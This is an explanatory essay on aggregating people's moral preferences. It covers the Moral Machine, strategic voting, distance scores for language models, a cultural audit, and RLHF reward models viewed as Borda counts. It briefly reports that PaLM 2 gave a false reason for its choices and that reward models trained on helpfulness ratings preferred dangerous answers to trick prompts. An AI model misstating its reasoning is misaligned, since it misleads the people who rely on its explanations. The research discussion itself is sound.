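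| Dilemmas on which the groups disagree | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| 33% | 28% |
| 50% | 26% |
| 67% | 21% |
| 83% | 13% |

Even if everyone is honest, the minority wins less than 30% of disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups' disagreement grows.

The minority does worse if people know how the system works and report false weights to influence it. The majority can choose a report that exactly cancels the minority's influence, whatever weights the minority reports. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where each group's report is its best reply to the other's. No stable outcome exists if the groups are close in size and almost completely opposed. They also argue informally that this can happen without coordination within either group.

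When respondents answer honestly, averaging treats a united minority better than majority voting does, so "tyranny of the majority" is a harsh description. If each dilemma were decided by majority vote, a united minority of 30% would win nothing. The result about strategic answers is more worrying, but it applies to people who know that their answers will determine how real cars behave. Visitors to a website modeled on personality quizzes had little reason to lie, so this result is mainly a warning about future systems.

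Feffer and colleagues consider other formulas, but each has a problem. Taking the median of each weight gives no individual a reason to lie, but the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest. Picking one person at random and using that person's weights also rewards honesty, and the minority would win 30% of disputes on average, but economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves too much to chance. If a carmaker made a new draw for every crash, its cars would treat identical crashes differently.

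Noothigattu and colleagues had already suggested a partial remedy, summarizing the voters with several models instead of one. This would keep a minority's views visible, but someone would still have to choose a rule for combining the models.

They also describe a more modest use of their approach at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that decides which organizations receive donated food. The voters there were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees. Many made as many as 100 comparisons, and models of their preferences predicted about 90% of their choices. These voters knew the subject and were affected by the results, neither of which was generally true of the Moral Machine's visitors.

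### Scoring language models by their distance from the average

The Moral Machine's averages have a second use as a yardstick. Researchers describe thousands of the crashes to a language model in words, estimate the model's nine AMCEs as if it were a participant, and calculate how far these are from the human ones:

$$D=\sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9}\left(\text{AMCE}_k^{\text{model}}-\text{AMCE}_k^{\text{people}}\right)^2}.$$

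A distance of 0 means all nine effects match. *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) used this measure on four early models and found GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closest to people. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) reports a distance of 0.85 for GPT-4o, with effects measured on a scale from −1 to 1.

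Larger models tend to be closer to the human average. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model versions with between 0.27 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The distance from the human average fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in size, so halving it would take a model about a thousand times larger. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller models.

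*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which adjusts a model's answers for each country without retraining it. The model answers as four personas per country, based on an international survey of values, and the method uses those answers to adjust the model's own. Across 20 countries, this reduced the distance between the models' answers and national averages by 10% to 24% for six of seven models and by 3% for the smallest.

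Takemoto's 2026 paper treats a shorter distance as better moral judgment, but the formula measures only similarity to an average. An example with two attributes shows the difference. Suppose half the population strongly favors the young and somewhat favors people of low status, while the other half ignores age and strongly favors people of high status.

| | Effect of being young | Effect of high status | Distance from the average |
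|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the population | +0.80 | −0.40 | 0.72 |
| Second half of the population | 0 | +0.80 | 0.72 |
| Model A | +0.40 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Model B | +0.80 | −0.40 | 0.72 |
| Model C | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

Model A gets a perfect score, although nobody in the population shares its preferences. Model B agrees completely with half the population and gets the worst score of the three. Model C, which ignores both age and status, scores between the two.

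Some evidence suggests that the Moral Machine's averages hide a split like this one. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) looked for several consistent rankings of the characters that could explain participants' choices. One ranking, which accounted for 59% of the choices, favored children and pregnant women over executives and criminals. Another, which accounted for 26%, favored doctors and executives over children and pregnant women. A third accounted for the remaining 15%.

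These are shares of choices, not of people, and one person may switch between rankings. The method can also find several rankings where no values are involved. When Chawla and colleagues asked language models which of two American cities was larger, most of the models seemed to have more than one ranking because they were confused about particular cities. Still, the result is a good reason to examine the rankings behind an average. Chawla and colleagues also found pairs of models that looked similar on average but had some conflicting rankings.

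Dao-Sy and colleagues point out that if three personas mildly favor something and one strongly opposes it, the average is mildly favorable. Their method therefore penalizes adjustments that move the model away from any one persona. But their main score compares the model with a single set of averages for each country, so it can't show whether the penalty protects anyone.

Models could also be scored against each group separately, but telling a model to imitate a group may not bring its answers closer to that group's. Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4o exaggerated the small difference between conservatives' and progressives' choices. When it played a progressive, its answers were further from those of real progressives (a distance of 1.16) than its ordinary answers were from those of people in general (0.85).

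The distance also penalizes a model for treating people equally. The human effect of age was 0.49. A model that ignored age, as the German ethics commission requires of cars, and matched people on everything else would have a distance of 0.49. A model with an age effect of 0.98, which would spare the young almost every time, would have the same distance.

A large distance between a model's average effects and people's can still be a useful warning that the model is behaving oddly. In Takemoto's 2023 study, the model furthest from people was Google's PaLM 2, which slightly tended to save the smaller group. When Takemoto asked why, its answer was often that fewer people would die, which was false. A developer would want to know about this regardless of what the public thinks about age or status.

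A short distance between a model's average effects and people's is less informative than a long one. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that even models which often agreed with people's moral choices could be much more certain than people were. It also reports that agreement only imperfectly predicted whether a model would change its answers when a change in context changed people's answers.

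### An audit that expects countries to differ

Ng and Kasneci tested whether models reflect differences between national averages. They rewrote the crashes as decisions in which a robot must choose which person or group to help first, and gave them to four models in the languages of the United States, China, Japan and Mexico. In one scenario, the robot chooses whether a chief executive or a homeless patient gets a rehabilitation session.

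The audit checks whether the models' choices rank the countries in the same order as in the Moral Machine results. For example, American participants had a stronger preference for saving the larger group than Japanese ones, so a model should choose the larger group more often in English than in Japanese. A score of 1 means every pair of countries is in the right order, and −1 means every pair is reversed. Across 57,600 decisions, the four models together scored only 0.09. The best, Mistral Large, scored 0.32. When the choice was between helping many people and helping few, GPT-4o usually gave the same answers for all four countries. All four models are well behind today's best, which may do better or worse.

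A preference about whom to save from death may be stronger or weaker when the stakes are lower. Comparing the order of countries instead of the size of effects avoids this problem. But the audit's benchmark is easy to misread. Japan's score of 0 for saving the larger group means that its preference was the weakest of the 117 countries compared, though Japanese participants still favored the larger group.

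If a robot gave the executive and the homeless patient the same chance in every country, Ng and Kasneci would call it "gradient erased", meaning that it ignores cultural differences. In this scenario, ignoring them seems right. Ng and Kasneci say that their benchmark describes preferences without prescribing them, and that developers should use it alongside rights-based constraints. For the rehabilitation session, a constraint against ranking patients by status would make the cultural comparison irrelevant.

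### Why training on comparisons works like a Borda count

Developers also use people's choices to train chatbots. In the method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give each answer a score $u$, on the assumption that

$$P(\text{a person prefers } a \text{ to } b)=\frac{e^{u(a)}}{e^{u(a)}+e^{u(b)}},$$

and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give answers with high scores.

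The formula assumes that one set of scores can describe everyone. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, asked what the scores mean when people differ in ways that the reward model's data doesn't record, such as income. They proved that the reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, provided that it can assign any score to any answer and is trained on unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often.

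Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted rate of winning against all the others equals its actual rate (apart from a small correction that keeps scores from becoming too large). An answer that wins more often therefore gets a higher score, and a Borda count measures that same average rate of winning. The AMCE has the same link to the Borda count, so it can mislead developers in the same way.

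If Ana, Ben and Chloe compared all eight chatbots in pairs, for example, the highest score would go to the one that asks first, says when it is unsure and keeps conversations private. Ben's favorite is the same except that it doesn't ask first, and he could make it win by ranking its three closest rivals last, even though one of them is his second choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate chatbot answers have the same incentive to misreport their preferences.

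Their main example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to mention the grants less. Suppose that 80% of users each lose 1 unit of benefit when it mentions them and the other 20% each gain 50. The average benefit of mentioning them is

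$$0.2\times 50-0.8\times 1=+9.2,$$

but the comparisons show only that 80% of users prefer an answer without the grants. If the poorer students gained half a unit instead of 50, the average would be −0.7 and the comparisons would be exactly the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that sees only such comparisons can always tell which answer has the higher average benefit. They add that giving more weight to extreme preferences would help in this case but could be dangerous in others.

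Differences in instructions can have the same effect as differences between people. In one public dataset, some raters chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness ratings preferred the dangerous answer 52% of the time, compared with 4% for one trained only on the harmlessness ratings and 25% for one trained on both.

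To detect such conflicts, they had the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer, which is wide when the ratings conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of the range reduced the preference for dangerous answers from 25% to 13%. It also reduced the model's accuracy in judging helpfulness from 68% to 66%. For the grants, a wide range would at least show the developer that some users disagree strongly.

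### From what people choose to what a machine should do

None of these formulas can turn a preference into an obligation. To get from the 49-point effect of age to the conclusion that cars should spare the young, a developer would need at least these premises:

- The people who answered are the right people to ask, or represent them.
- Their choices show what they think cars should do.
- The formula that combines their choices is fair to those who disagree.
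- The resulting rule violates nobody's rights.
- When all of this is true, public preference is a good enough reason to adopt the rule.

The Moral Machine gives only weak support to the first two. Its volunteers were mostly young, as far as we know, so older people, who would lose most from the rule, had little say in it. The dilemmas also didn't let anyone choose equal treatment.

Statistics can show what each formula would do, but not which one is fair. In the model of the two groups, majority vote, honest averaging and random selection each decide a different share of the disputes in the minority's favor. A developer who picks one of them is making a political choice, even if the code only computes an average.

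Better data would not establish the fourth premise either. A program that perfectly matched the voters in the Swiss citizenship study would discriminate as they did, rejecting people because of where they came from.

The best case for letting public preferences decide is that a machine sometimes has to do something before philosophers agree on what is right. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that society's combined judgment is a workable substitute when nobody can state the correct principles. They quote an argument by Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's moral views may produce better decisions than any one person would make, because individual mistakes cancel out. They would still give priority to ethical and legal principles wherever society can agree on them.

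But averaging cancels mistakes only if people make different ones. It won't remove a prejudice that most people share, and it wouldn't in the Swiss case.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, draws on work by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues to make a broader case against treating preferences as values. People may be misinformed, or may have learned to want little because they have never had much. A survey also records what individuals want but not why, and many jobs have standards that don't depend on what individuals want. Nurses and doctors, for instance, have different priorities, and an average of the two might suit neither job. Li would have developers work out norms for each use of AI with the people it affects, including disadvantaged groups, who have proposed different rules for AI than developers have.

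This approach also has drawbacks. Li notes that the affected groups have to do the work of explaining their values, and that some have fewer resources for it than others. People may still disagree after a long discussion, and then somebody has to count votes or decide for them.

Both positions allow some decisions to rest on preferences once principles have ruled out the unacceptable options, so they are easier to combine than they appear. Allocating food donations in Pittsburgh is a good candidate for this approach. Several organizations could reasonably receive the same delivery, the people affected can take part in the vote, and a poor decision is less serious than a death and easier to correct. A rule that ranks pedestrians by age meets none of these conditions.
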